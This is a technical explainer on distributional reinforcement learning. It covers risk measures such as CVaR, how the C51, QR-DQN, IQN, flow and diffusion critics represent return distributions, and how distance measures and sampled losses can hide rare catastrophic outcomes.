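# Using return distributions to make reinforcement learning agents cautious or risk-seeking, and to find catastrophic outcomes

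## Returns, return distributions and rare disasters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions that earn as much reward as possible. Most methods estimate the average total reward that follows each decision, and the agent chooses the one with the highest average. Distributional reinforcement learning instead estimates the probability of each possible total, because two decisions with the same average can carry very different risks. With these probabilities, a designer can make the agent avoid the worst outcomes or seek the best ones, and can in principle look for rare disasters before they happen.

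### The decision process

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, which includes everything about the present that affects what happens next, such as a robot's position and speed. The agent takes an action a, then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state, both of which may be random. "Markov" means that their probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy, written π, gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

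The return is the total reward from some point onward, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return. Discounting also keeps the total finite when the process never stops. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, as *Online Inference in Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning* (2026) assumes, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. Many tasks, such as games, do end, and one run from start to finish is called an episode. Designers of such tasks sometimes set γ to 1.

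The same action in the same state can lead to different returns on different runs. The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the mean return of an agent that takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Taking the mean is an old habit. Bellemare (2023), in the lecture *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, quotes a remark from 1957 by the mathematician Richard Bellman, for whom it was already "fairly unanimously accepted" that some average of the possible outcomes should measure a policy's value. Bellman's name is also on the equation that makes Q-values learnable:

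Q(s,a) = E[R] + γ E[Q(S′,A′)]

Here E is the mean, S′ is the next state and A′ is the action the policy takes there. The mean return from the current state equals the mean of the next reward plus the discounted mean return from the next state. An agent can therefore learn before an episode ends, using temporal-difference learning. After each step, it moves its estimate for the old state a little towards the sum of the reward it just received and its discounted estimate for the new state.

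### From the mean to the whole distribution

Let Z(s,a) be the return itself, a random quantity whose mean is Q(s,a). The return distribution is the set of probabilities of all the values that Z(s,a) can take under a given policy. It obeys an equation of the same form, the distributional Bellman equation:

Z(s,a) =ᴰ R + γ Z(S′,A′)

The D over the equals sign means that the two sides are equal in distribution. They take each value with the same probability, but may differ on any single run. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) identify three sources of randomness on the right-hand side: the reward, the next state and action, and the return from there. One computes the right-hand side by taking the return distribution of each possible next state and action, shrinking it towards zero by the factor γ, shifting it by the reward, and mixing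 the results in proportion to how likely each next step is.

In the lecture, Bellemare uses the example of a process with a single state. Each step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and γ is one half. The mean return is 1, and the return is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. This distribution satisfies the equation, because halving the return spreads it evenly between 0 and 1, and then adding 1 with probability one half spreads it evenly between 0 and 2 again.

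Bellemare and colleagues proved that for a fixed policy, exactly one set of return distributions satisfies the equation, and that repeatedly applying the right-hand side to an initial guess leads to that set. If the agent instead keeps changing its policy to take whichever action has the highest mean return, the means still converge, but the distributions may not.

The equation is much older than the current interest in it. In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), Howard and Matheson maximised the "certain equivalent" of the reward instead of its mean. This is the sure amount that a decision-maker with a constant attitude to risk would accept in place of the gamble. Sobel then derived the distributional equation, in terms of cumulative probabilities, in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (1982), as a lemma for a formula for the variance of the return. Morimura,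 Sugiyama and colleagues called it the distributional Bellman equation in *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2012), and built learning methods on it for users who want to avoid a small chance of a large loss or to seek rare big wins. Bellemare and colleagues revived the idea in 2017, arguing that the distribution is central to reinforcement learning and not only useful in special methods for risk. Their agent learned return distributions for Atari 2600 video games and achieved the best results of the time on a number of them. It still chose the action with the highest mean, so learning the distribution did not make it more cautious than its predecessors.

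Sobel gave a small example of two policies with similar mean returns but very different return distributions. With γ = 1/2, one policy always gets a return of exactly 3. The other waits in a state with no reward, and at each step has a 20% chance of moving to a state that gives a reward of 10 per step from then on. The waiting policy has a slightly higher mean return, 10/3, with a variance of about 13.9. Its return is 10 if the move comes at the first chance, 5 at the second and 2.5 at the third, so the policy with the higher mean gets 2.5 or less in 64% of runs.

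The same paper explains why replacing the mean with another criterion is harder than it looks. If one plan has at least as high a mean as another from every state, its mean is still at least as high when both plans begin with the same extra step. Algorithms that improve a policy step by step rely on this property. With variance, adding the same first step can change how two plans compare. In Sobel's counterexample, two plans give guaranteed returns of 1 and 0, so both have zero variance. If both begin with the same gamble, which leads either to the plan itself or to a state worth 2, the variance of the second plan becomes four times that of the first.

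### Quantiles, value at risk and conditional value at risk

A robot might have to choose between two actions, a risky shortcut and a safe detour. The shortcut returns 0 with probability 0.999 and −1000 with probability 0.001, when the robot wrecks itself, so its mean return is −1. The detour always returns −2 because it takes slightly longer.

An agent that compares means takes the shortcut. This can be reasonable for a firm with a large fleet. Over a million such trips, it would lose about 1 million with the shortcut and 2 million with the safe action, and it can replace the wrecked robots. The case is different if there is only one robot, or if the −1000 stands for harm to a person. An agent that judges actions by their mean return is risk-neutral. A risk-averse agent gives extra weight to bad returns, and a risk-seeking agent to good ones. Which of these is sensible depends on circumstances.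 In a 1980 experiment that Bellemare cites, well-fed birds preferred a sure amount of food to a 50–50 gamble, while hungry birds preferred the gamble.

To make such preferences exact, one needs the quantiles of the return. The quantile at level τ is the smallest return x such that a return of x or less has probability at least τ. Value at risk, or VaR, is the quantile at a chosen level α. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst fraction α of returns:

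CVaR at α = (1/α) × the integral of the quantiles from level 0 to level α

Here α is always the probability mass in the tail of bad returns, so a small α refers to the few worst returns. *Lecture 9* of a reinforcement learning course (Poupart, 2025) uses the same convention for VaR. Finance papers often count losses as positive numbers and use a confidence level instead. A confidence level of 0.999 for losses corresponds to α = 0.001 for returns.

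| Criterion | Risky action | Safe action | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1 | −2 | Risky |
| VaR, α = 0.01 | 0 | −2 | Risky |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | −100 | −2 | Safe |
| VaR, α = 0.001 | −1000 | −2 | Safe |
| CVaR, α = 0.001 | −1000 | −2 | Safe |

The −100 is the average of the worst 1% of outcomes, made up of the 0.1% that end in disaster and another 0.9% that return 0. VaR at the same level is 0, because it depends on a single point of the distribution and the disaster takes up less than 1%. If the disaster returned −1,000,000 instead of −1,000, VaR at α = 0.01 would still be 0, but CVaR would fall to −100,000. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, count this ability to quantify dangers beyond VaR among the main advantages of CVaR. For any α from 0.001 upward, the CVaR of the risky action is −1/α, so the safe action is better at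 every level below one half. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean, and the risky action is better again.

Several versions of CVaR are in use, often under the name expected shortfall. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, pointed out that most of them agree for continuous distributions but may differ when the distribution has jumps. The risky action's return distribution consists of two jumps. At α = 0.01, the mean of all returns at or below the VaR is −1, since every return is 0 or less. The mean of the returns strictly below the VaR is −1000. The definition above includes just enough of the zero returns to make up the worst 1%, and gives −100. Acerbi and Tasche found that this last version remains coherent for any distribution, meaning that it satisfies a standard set of consistency requirements for risk measures.

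The mean and variance are not enough to compute any of this. The standard deviation of the risky action's return is about 31.6. A bell curve with that spread and a mean of −1 has a CVaR of about −85 at α = 0.01, which happens to be fairly close to the true value. But its VaR is about −75 instead of 0, and a return of −1000 would be practically impossible, since it is more than 31 standard deviations below the mean. Morimura and colleagues criticised earlier methods for assuming a bell curve and offered two shapes with fatter tails, but neither fits a distribution with nearly all its probability at 0 and a tiny amount at −1000. More recent methods drop the fixed shape and store either probabilities on a grid of returns or a list of quantiles.

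### Randomness in the world and ignorance in the agent

An agent can be unsure of a return for two reasons. The world may be random, so that even a perfect model could not predict the outcome with certainty (aleatoric uncertainty), or the agent may not have seen enough data to know the probabilities (epistemic uncertainty).

Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004) make the same distinction in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, using the terms internal and parametric variance. Internal variance is how much returns differ when the same policy is run many times from the same state in a perfectly known model. Parametric variance is how much the estimated mean return differs between models built from separately collected sets of data. They applied the distinction to a mail-order firm deciding which of its roughly 1.72 million customers should receive a catalogue. The firm cared only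 about parametric variance, because the luck of individual customers averages out over so many people. Its estimate of future profit, $5.88 on the full data, had a standard deviation of 6.4% when based on 0.66 million transactions and 2.9% when based on 16.26 million. More data reduces parametric variance but does not change how random each customer's behavior is.

A return distribution is meant to describe aleatoric uncertainty, as Bellemare and colleagues state explicitly. *Value Flows* (2025) names the environment's transitions and the policy as the main sources of this randomness, so an agent that picks actions at random will have spread-out returns even if nothing else in its world is random. The distributions that agents learn in practice also include spread from the learning process. For a system that trained robots to grasp objects, Bellemare lists motor noise and limited sensors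 as causes of spread, along with the learned function's approximation errors and changes in the policy during training.

The distinction matters most for disasters that the agent has never met. If an agent has tried the risky action 1,000 times, there is a 37% chance that it has never received the −1000. In that case, an agent that learns only from those tries will predict that the risky action always returns 0. Its CVaR for that action will be 0 at every α, against −2 for the safe one, so it will take the risky action even at the most cautious setting of α. The learned distribution contains no sign of the problem, since it would look the same after a million harmless tries. After 3,000 tries, about one agent in twenty would still not have received the −1000.

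## How the return distribution is represented

Many ways of representing a return distribution lose the rare, extreme returns that matter for risk, even when the agent has encountered them.

Storing the mean return takes one number for each state and action, but storing the full distribution can take a huge number of them. In Bellemare's example, a process pays 0 or 1 at each step. With γ = 1/2, every sequence of rewards gives a different total, so there are two possible returns after one step, four after two, and more than a billion after 30. With γ = 1, many sequences share a total and only 31 returns are possible after 30 steps, but a general method cannot rely on this. A finite collection of parameters cannot represent every probability distribution, as Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fully Parameterized Quantile Function for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*.

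Practical methods therefore describe the return distribution with a limited set of numbers, called the representation. A Bellman update usually produces a distribution that these numbers can't represent exactly, so a projection step replaces it with the nearest distribution they can represent. In the methods below, the agent's critic, a neural network that predicts returns, computes the numbers from the state.

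### Fixed returns with learned probabilities

In 2017, Bellemare and colleagues represented the return distribution using 51 fixed returns, which they call atoms, evenly spaced from −10 to 10. For each action, the network in their agent, C51, outputs one probability per atom.

After each step, C51 finds the action with the highest mean return in the next state and looks up the 51 probabilities for that action. It moves every atom z to r + γz, where r is the reward from that step. The moved atoms rarely land exactly on grid points, so C51 splits each one's probability between the two nearest points, giving the closer point more. If r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the atom at 2 moves to 2.48, so 80% of its probability goes to 2.4 and 20% to 2.8. If an atom moves past either end of the grid, C51 puts its probability on the end point it passed. The network then learns to predict the resulting probabilities,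 much as an image classifier learns to sort pictures into 51 categories.

The designer has to choose the range of returns in advance. On a grid from −10 to 10, the robot's 0.1% risk of losing 1000 on the shortcut becomes a 0.1% risk of losing 10. The shortcut's CVaR at α = 0.01 is then −1 instead of −100, so even a cautious agent prefers it to the detour, which always returns −2. Bellemare and colleagues chose their range from preliminary experiments on five games. They note that it treats all more extreme returns as equivalent and present this as a way to build in assumptions about the task, but this assumption is a bad one for an agent that is supposed to avoid disasters.

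A wider grid causes a different error. With 51 atoms from −1000 to 1000, neighbouring atoms are 40 apart. This grid represents the shortcut exactly, since 0 and −1000 are both atoms, but it turns the detour's certain −2 into a 95% chance of 0 and a 5% chance of −40. The detour's mean is still −2, but its CVaR falls to −40 at both α = 0.01 and α = 0.05. The shortcut's CVaR at α = 0.05 is −20, so an agent using that α would again take the shortcut. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) note in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that C51 preserves the mean but overestimates the variance. A finer grid reduces the error, and in the tests by Bellemare and colleagues on the five games, more atoms always gave better scores.

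### Learned returns at fixed probabilities

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) reverses this scheme. Its agent, QR-DQN, fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. It divides the distribution into N slices of equal probability and stores one return for each, the quantile at the slice's midpoint. With N = 100, these are the quantiles at 0.5%, 1.5% and so on up to 99.5%. The stored returns can take any value, so the designer does not need to know their range.

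The agent learns each quantile with the quantile loss. If q is the current estimate for level τ and y is a sampled return, the loss is:

τ × (y − q) if y is at or above q

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

At τ = 0.01, a sample below the estimate q adds 99 times as much to the loss, per unit of distance, as a sample above it. The average loss is smallest when 1% of the samples fall below q, so q is the 1% quantile.

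For one update, the agent adds the reward to each of the N discounted returns it has stored for the next state and action. It then compares each of these N target samples with each of its N current estimates. In the simplest version, an estimate rises by ητ when a target is at or above it and falls by η(1 − τ) when a target is below it, where η is the step size. For the Atari games, Dabney, Rowland and colleagues also tried a loss that squares small errors, which smooths the learning.

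With N quantiles, QR-DQN can represent a bad event only if its probability is at least 1/(2N), the lowest quantile level. The table shows the result of storing the shortcut's exact return distribution with C51 or QR-DQN.

| Representation of the shortcut | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact distribution | −1 | −100 |
| 51 atoms from −10 to 10 | −0.01 | −1 |
| 51 atoms from −1000 to 1000 | −1 | −100 |
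| 100 quantiles | 0 | 0 |
| 500 quantiles | −2 | −200 |
| 1,000 quantiles | −1 | −100 |

Suppose a disaster with a return of −1000 has a probability of 0.1%, and the return is otherwise 0. With 100 quantiles, the lowest level is 0.5%. The return is 0 at that level and every higher one, so the representation misses the disaster and its mean is 0. With 500 quantiles, the lowest level is 0.1%, where the return is −1000. That value represents a 0.2% slice of the distribution, so the disaster is given twice its true probability. With 1,000 quantiles, each slice is 0.1% wide and the disaster is given the correct probability.

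The CVaR estimate is also unstable with 500 quantiles. The lowest quantile level falls exactly on the jump in the distribution, and Dabney, Rowland and colleagues proved that a quantile has no unique best value there. Any value between −1000 and 0 gives the same error, so the estimated CVaR after training could be anything from −200 to 0. The problem can return as more quantiles are added. With 1,500, the second-lowest level falls on the jump.

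Dabney, Rowland and colleagues point out that using more quantiles helps QR-DQN distinguish low-probability events at both ends of the distribution. They used 200 quantiles for the Atari games, so their agent could not have represented a disaster with a probability below 0.25%.

Even with enough quantiles, an agent takes a very long time to learn how bad a rare disaster is. The simple update depends on whether a target lies below the estimate but not on how far below, so a return of −1000 moves the estimate no further than a return of −1 would. Suppose the lowest of 1,000 estimates starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, the initial value in a small gridworld experiment by Dabney, Rowland and colleagues. Each harmless trip raises the estimate by 0.00005, and each disaster lowers it by about 0.1. If one trip in 1,000 ends in disaster, the estimate falls by about 0.00005 per trip on average,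 so it needs about 20 million trips to reach −1000. A designer can shorten this by rescaling the returns or using larger steps, but that requires some idea of how large the losses are. C51 avoids this problem because it only has to learn the probability of its lowest atom, but its range must be set correctly from the start.

### The quantile function as a network

The implicit quantile networks (IQN) of Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues take a level τ as an input alongside the state and output the quantile at that level for each action. Because the levels are not fixed in advance, the network can output any quantile, including the one at 0.01%.

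Each update draws one random set of levels for the current state and another for the next state, and applies the quantile loss to all pairs. Eight levels per set gave most of the long-term improvement in game scores. To choose an action, the agent averages the quantiles at 32 random levels. The designer doesn't set a range or a number of quantiles, and according to the paper, the error depends on the size of the network and the amount of training.

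This moves the difficulty of representing rare disasters into training. With eight random levels, fewer than one update in a hundred includes a level from the lowest 0.1%. The network also has to output −1000 just below the 0.1% level and 0 just above it. It receives the level as 64 cosine waves of different frequencies, and even the fastest wave changes by only 2% between level 0 and level 0.1%. The network can learn to turn this small change into a jump of 1000, but it more easily learns a gradual slope, which spreads the loss over harmless levels or understates it.

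Drawing levels at random also adds noise to the agent's choices. Even with a perfect network, 32 levels drawn from the whole range would miss the disaster 97% of the time, and the estimated mean for the shortcut would be 0. In most of the other cases it would be about −31. If the agent estimates CVaR at α = 0.01 by drawing levels only from the lowest 1%, its estimates average −100, which is correct, but they have a standard deviation of about 53.

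Yang and colleagues let the agent choose its levels. In their method, the fully parameterized quantile function or FQF, a second network divides the distribution into 32 slices of unequal width, and a network like IQN's supplies the quantile at the midpoint of each slice. The second network learns where to put the boundaries. For a boundary at level b, between slices with midpoints m₁ and m₂, the slope of the approximation error is

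2q(b) − q(m₁) − q(m₂)

where q(τ) is the quantile at level τ. The slope is zero when the quantile at the boundary lies halfway between the values of the two slices. Following it produces narrow slices where returns change quickly and wide ones where they hardly change.

In principle, this could store the shortcut's distribution exactly, using two slices with a boundary at 0.1%, but the learning rule would probably not find that boundary. Yang and colleagues start with equal slices, so the lowest one covers 3.1% of the probability and has its midpoint at 1.6%. The shortcut's quantile is 0 at that midpoint and at every boundary and midpoint above it, so all the slopes are zero and no boundary moves. The method can refine a tail that already affects the quantiles it computes, such as one that worsens gradually, but it has no slope to move a boundary towards an isolated disaster below its lowest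 midpoint.

All four methods became known through Atari games, where each improved on the one before. In the comparison by Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, the median score was 79% of human performance for DQN (the older agent that learns only means), 178% for C51, 193% for QR-DQN and 218% for IQN. FQF then set a record in 2019 for agents trained on a single machine. These results are now dated, and they provide little information about tails, because the agents chose actions by mean return and the scores were averages.

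### Quantiles in the wrong order

By definition, the 2% quantile of a distribution cannot be lower than the 1% quantile. QR-DQN and IQN estimate the two separately, and neither method enforces this order, so the estimates can come out reversed. This error is called quantile crossing. *Non-decreasing Quantile Function Network with Efficient Exploration for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates it with the curves that IQN learned for the game Breakout.

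Crossing, where a higher quantile level has a lower estimate, does not affect an agent that averages all its quantiles, because a mean doesn't depend on their order. It can affect CVaR, which uses only the lowest levels. If an agent with 100 quantiles estimates −40 at the 0.5% level and −100 at the 1.5% level, its CVaR at α = 0.01 is −40, even though the next estimate is worse. Sorting the estimates fixes this when the agent has the complete list. It does not help an agent that queries an IQN only at levels below 1%, because the misplaced value is outside that range.

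The usual remedy is to design the network so that its quantile estimates are always in order. In the 2021 paper, the network outputs the increases from one quantile to the next, restricts them to zero or more, and adds them up. *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) obtains the same guarantee by using activation functions that cannot be negative. Both methods make the estimates consistent with each other but not necessarily correct, since a network that estimated every quantile as zero would also keep them in order.

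### A bell curve

A much smaller representation stores only the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic* (Duan, Guan and colleagues, 2020) uses it for robot control, in an agent usually called DSAC. In an update, the agent draws a return from the next state's bell curve, discounts it and adds the reward. It then adjusts the current mean and standard deviation to make the result more likely. The designer does not have to specify a range or a grid, which Duan and colleagues consider an advantage because different tasks need different grids. However, the method assumes that every return distribution is a bell curve.

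A bell curve with the correct mean and standard deviation assigns almost no probability to the shortcut's return of −1000. It also puts the mean of the best 1% of returns at about +83, although the shortcut never returns more than 0. A risk-seeking agent would therefore be drawn to the shortcut by positive returns that it can't produce.

The training rules shrink the tail further. To keep learning stable, Duan and colleagues clip target returns that lie far from the current mean, such as a loss of 1000, when they update the standard deviation. Their returns also include a bonus for acting randomly, so the learned spread does not come from the task's rewards alone.

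None of this is a defect for the purpose of the original *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic*, which was to prevent the critic from overestimating mean returns. The paper showed that learning a distribution helps because it adapts the size of the updates. Its successor, *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Three Refinements* (2023), keeps the bell curve and also chooses actions by their mean return. It argues that an accurate mean matters more than an accurate distribution when the goal is the highest expected return.

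### Flow and diffusion critics

In 2025 and 2026, several groups replaced fixed shapes and lists of quantiles with generative models like those that produce images. These critics generate one return at a time. A flow critic starts with a random number from a simple distribution and moves it in small steps until it becomes a possible return, with the network giving the direction and speed at each step. The returns generated from many random starts together form the distribution.

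To train the network, the agent draws a starting number x and a target return y, which is again the reward plus a discounted return from the next state. It then picks a random point on the straight line from x to y, and the network learns to output the velocity y − x at that point. In principle, the network can learn a distribution of any shape.

Some additions that help these critics train can make it harder to learn about the tails of the return distribution. *Value Flows* uses the flow to estimate the variance of the return, then weights training examples based on that variance. *FlowCritic* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) generates returns in five steps from a bell-shaped distribution and discards extremely high ones, because outliers disturb the training. In policy updates, it also gives less weight to states where the returns are widely spread relative to their mean. The shortcut's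 return has a standard deviation about 32 times the size of its mean, so a policy trained this way would learn very little from the place where the disaster can happen.

Diffusion critics generate returns by starting from noise and gradually removing it, and the distributions they learn may collapse into a bell curve. Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Bridge Critics* that this happens because every Bellman update adds a new approximation error, and the sum of many independent errors is approximately bell-shaped. Their proof assumes that the errors are independent and average out to zero, and it holds as γ approaches 1, so it points to a risk but doesn't establish a general law. In a small demonstration, though, a distribution with several peaks did lose them over repeated updates.

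Their own critic uses quantiles again. It starts from a quantile level τ instead of noise and moves it to the matching return in five steps. Training combines the quantile loss with a small term that pulls each estimate towards the corresponding value in a sorted list of targets, which reduces quantile crossing but does not rule it out. On five simulated robot tasks, the critic led to higher returns than IQN, DSAC and Value Flows, for instance 5,907 on the humanoid task against 4,729, 3,443 and 4,950. These are averages over three training runs and do not measure how accurately the critic estimates the tails of the distribution. The critic also drops its largest quantile estimates to avoid overestimation, so it would be poorly suited to a risk-seeking agent.

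### A direct comparison of the tails

Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, measured tail errors. They suspected a fault in the usual training of flow critics, which pairs starting numbers with target returns at random. The same starting number may be paired with a low return in one update and a high one in the next, so the network learns a direction in between and generates returns that never occur. They instead draw a batch of each, sort both, and pair them in order from lowest to highest. They call this coupling.

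The test was a small decision problem about replacing a machine, where the goal was the highest CVaR at α = 0.1. The best achievable CVaR is −18.50, and the policy with the highest mean return has a CVaR of −20.08. The coupled and uncoupled flows had the same network, starting weights and data, and differed only in the sorting. Each method had six training runs. The tail error is the average distance between the learned and true quantiles over the lowest 10% of quantile levels, in the state where the decision is made.

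| Critic | Runs that found the best policy | Tail error |
|---|---|---|
| C51 | 6 of 6 | 1.3 |
| IQN | 6 of 6 | 5.3 |
| Coupled flow | 5 of 6 | 7.8–8.3 |
| Value Flows | 5 of 6 | 8.6 |
| Uncoupled flow | 0 of 6 | 48.1–49.4 |

C51, the oldest and simplest representation, had the most accurate tail. IQN found the best policy every time even though its tail error was four times as large, so finding a good policy is only weak evidence that the predicted tail is accurate. Without sorting, the flow always ended up with the risk-neutral policy, and increasing the number of steps from 2 to 32 did not change this.

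The critics ranked similarly in a larger test with a simulated robot arm, where they all predicted the returns of one fixed policy. Groom and colleagues compared the predictions with 200 actual runs from each of 1,578 situations. The typical distance between predicted and observed distributions was 12.2 for C51, 16.7 for IQN, 18.6 for the coupled flow and 54.2 for Value Flows. So far, flow critics have not been more accurate than a grid with a suitable range, even though they can represent any shape. Neither test involved very rare events. A tail mass of 10% is a hundred times the probability of the disaster on the shortcut, and 200 runs would usually include no such disaster.

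Groom and colleagues also note a limit of coupling that matters for disasters. In the machine problem, they could draw many possible next states for each action. A fixed set of recorded data normally contains one next state per recorded step, so the sorting covers only the returns that follow from that state. The critic then learns the average of the separate quantile curves and underestimates the spread. If the shortcut leads either to a safe state worth 0 or to a wreck worth −1000, each state's quantile curve is flat, and their weighted average is −1 at every level. The critic would store the shortcut as a certain return of −1, with a CVaR of −1 at every α, and a cautious agent would choose it over the detour.

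## How the distance between distributions is measured

Finding the nearest distribution that an agent can store requires a measure of distance. In distributional reinforcement learning, researchers also use such measures to prove that repeated Bellman updates lead to the true return distributions. During training, a measure defines the projection and the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. A measure that works well in proofs can fail in training, so the convergence proofs for C51 and QR-DQN use different measures from the ones that train them.

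### Five measures

Let F(x) and G(x) be the probabilities that two distributions assign to a return of x or less. The Wasserstein distance is the average gap between their quantiles at the same level:

W = the integral of |quantile of F at τ − quantile of G at τ| over τ from 0 to 1

Variants of the Wasserstein distance raise the gap between the two distributions' quantiles to a power p, average the result over all quantile levels, and then take the p-th root. The strictest variant, W∞, is the largest gap at any quantile level.

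The Cramér distance compares probabilities at the same return instead of returns at the same level:

Cramér = the square root of the integral of (F(x) − G(x))² over all returns x

Some papers use the name for the squared quantity, without the root.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of returns. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over returns x drawn from P. It is infinite if P can produce a return that has zero probability under Q, and it generally differs from the divergence from Q to P.

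Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel, a function k(x,y) that measures how similar two returns are. The squared MMD is the mean similarity of two draws from the first distribution, plus the mean similarity of two draws from the second, minus twice the mean similarity between a draw from the first and a draw from the second. With k(x,y) = −|x − y|, the squared MMD is twice the squared Cramér distance.

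The robot's shortcut loses 1000 with probability 0.001. The table compares its true return distribution with a learned copy that always predicts 0. The third column repeats the comparison for a loss of 1,000,000.

| Measure | Missed loss of 1000 | Missed loss of 1,000,000 | Does the Bellman update contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 1 | 1000 | Yes, by γ |
| Cramér | 0.032 | 1 | Yes, by √γ |
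| Total variation | 0.001 | 0.001 | No |
| KL, true to learned | infinite | infinite | No |
| KL, learned to true | 0.001 | 0.001 | No |
| MMD, k = exp(−(x − y)²) | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | Not in general |

Only the Wasserstein and Cramér distances depend on how large the missed loss is. These numbers come from comparing the copy with the true distribution, but if the copy were compared with data that contain no disaster, every measure would give 0.

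### Which distances shrink under Bellman updates

A Bellman update contracts under some distance if it multiplies the distance between any two sets of return distributions by at most a fixed factor below 1. The distance between two sets is the largest distance between their distributions at any state and action. Since the update leaves the true distributions unchanged, a contraction brings any estimate closer to them each time.

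Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, each update reduces the Wasserstein distance between return distributions to at most γ times its previous value. With γ = 0.99, at most 37% of the initial error is left after 100 updates and 0.004% after 1,000. The distance shrinks because the update scales both distributions by γ, which multiplies the gaps between their quantiles by γ. Adding the same reward to both leaves the gaps unchanged, and mixing over next states cannot produce a distance larger than the largest distance between the distributions being mixed.

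Scaling returns by γ multiplies the integral in the Cramér distance by γ, and therefore multiplies the distance, which is the integral's square root, by √γ. This factor is about 0.995 when γ = 0.99, so the same reduction takes twice as many updates as under the Wasserstein distance. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Regularized Wasserstein Loss* (2022) gives the general rule that the factor is γ^(1/p) for a distance computed by raising the gap between F and G to the power p, integrating, and taking the p-th root. The Wasserstein distance is the case p = 1.

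Total variation does not contract because shrinking two distributions does not make them overlap. Suppose a process always gives a reward of 0 and the initial estimate is that the return is always 10. Successive updates change the estimate to 9.9, 9.801 and so on. The Wasserstein distance to the truth falls each time, but total variation stays at 1 and the KL divergence stays infinite. However, *Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that an update never increases total variation and that, under mild conditions, the estimates converge in total variation at a geometric rate.

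Under MMD, whether the update contracts depends on the kernel. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) gives a general test for whether a kernel makes the update contract, and a numerical search found 11 new kernels that do. The kernel −|x − y|^a, with a between 0 and 2, contracts the squared MMD by γ^a. The Gaussian kernel in the table does not contract in general, because it levels off and treats two returns that are 1000 apart as no more different than two that are 100 apart. It still works well in practice. Debes and Tuytelaars suggest this is because bounded rewards keep discounted returns within a bounded range, where their numerical tests indicate that the Gaussian kernel can contract.

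They also found that kernels with faster contraction tend to be worse at distinguishing distributions. The extreme case is a = 2, the power kernel with the fastest contraction, where the squared MMD reduces to twice the squared difference between the two means. Under that kernel, the shortcut is at distance 0 from a guaranteed return of −1, even though the shortcut can end in disaster.

MMD is still attractive when the return has several components. Computing the Wasserstein distance exactly in that case takes time proportional to m³ log m for m samples, so *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) uses MMD as a tractable substitute.

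### When the policy changes too

These results hold for a fixed policy. If the agent switches to the action with the highest estimated mean at each step of learning, the update may not contract under any distance. Bellemare and colleagues give an example with two states. The first leads to the second without a reward. In the second, the agent chooses between two actions that end the episode. The safe action always gives a reward of 0, and the risky action gives 1 + ε or −1 + ε with equal probability. The risky action has the higher mean, ε.

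Suppose ε is 0.01, there is no discounting, and the estimates are correct except that the gamble's payoffs are 0.02 too low. The largest Wasserstein error is then 0.02. The gamble's estimated mean is −0.01, so the agent prefers the safe action, and the update gives the first state a certain return of 0. That state's true return under the best policy is 1.01 or −0.99. Its Wasserstein error is therefore 1, which is 50 times the largest initial error, although its estimated mean is off by only 0.01.

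With ε = 0, the two actions have the same mean, and some rules for breaking ties make the agent alternate between them forever. The estimated mean of the first state stays at 0, but its CVaR at α = 0.5 keeps switching between 0 and −1. If only one policy is optimal, the agent eventually settles on it, and the estimated distributions then converge because the update for a fixed policy is a contraction.

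### Why sampled Wasserstein losses mislead

An agent learns from individual transitions, so it needs a loss whose sample gradients average to the gradient of the true loss. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) proved that the Wasserstein distance lacks this property.

The shortcut illustrates the problem. Suppose the critic knows that the return is either 0 or −1000 and only has to learn the probability q of the disaster. The true Wasserstein loss is 1000 × |q − 0.001|, which is smallest at the correct value, 0.001. But each trip supplies only one return. The distance between that return and the learned distribution is 1000q after a harmless trip and 1000(1 − q) after a disaster. The average over many trips is

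0.999 × 1000q + 0.001 × 1000(1 − q) = 1 + 998q

This is smallest at q = 0, so training would teach the critic that the disaster is impossible, even if the disaster appears in the data at exactly the right rate. Larger batches help only if they contain more than 692 trips, because the best q is the median share of disasters per batch, which is 0 up to that size. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues proved that no batch size is safe in general. For every batch size, there is a random outcome for which the sampled loss is lowest when the critic predicts a single outcome with certainty.

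The squared Cramér distance avoids the bias. In the same example, its average over single trips is smallest at q = 0.001, because the mean, not the median, minimizes the average squared error. The KL divergence from the data to the model also has unbiased gradients. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues compared the three losses by training networks to predict the year a song was written, between 1922 and 2011. The network trained with the sampled Wasserstein loss did significantly worse than the others, and the one trained with the Cramér distance came closest to the right year. It even had the lowest Wasserstein loss on the test songs.

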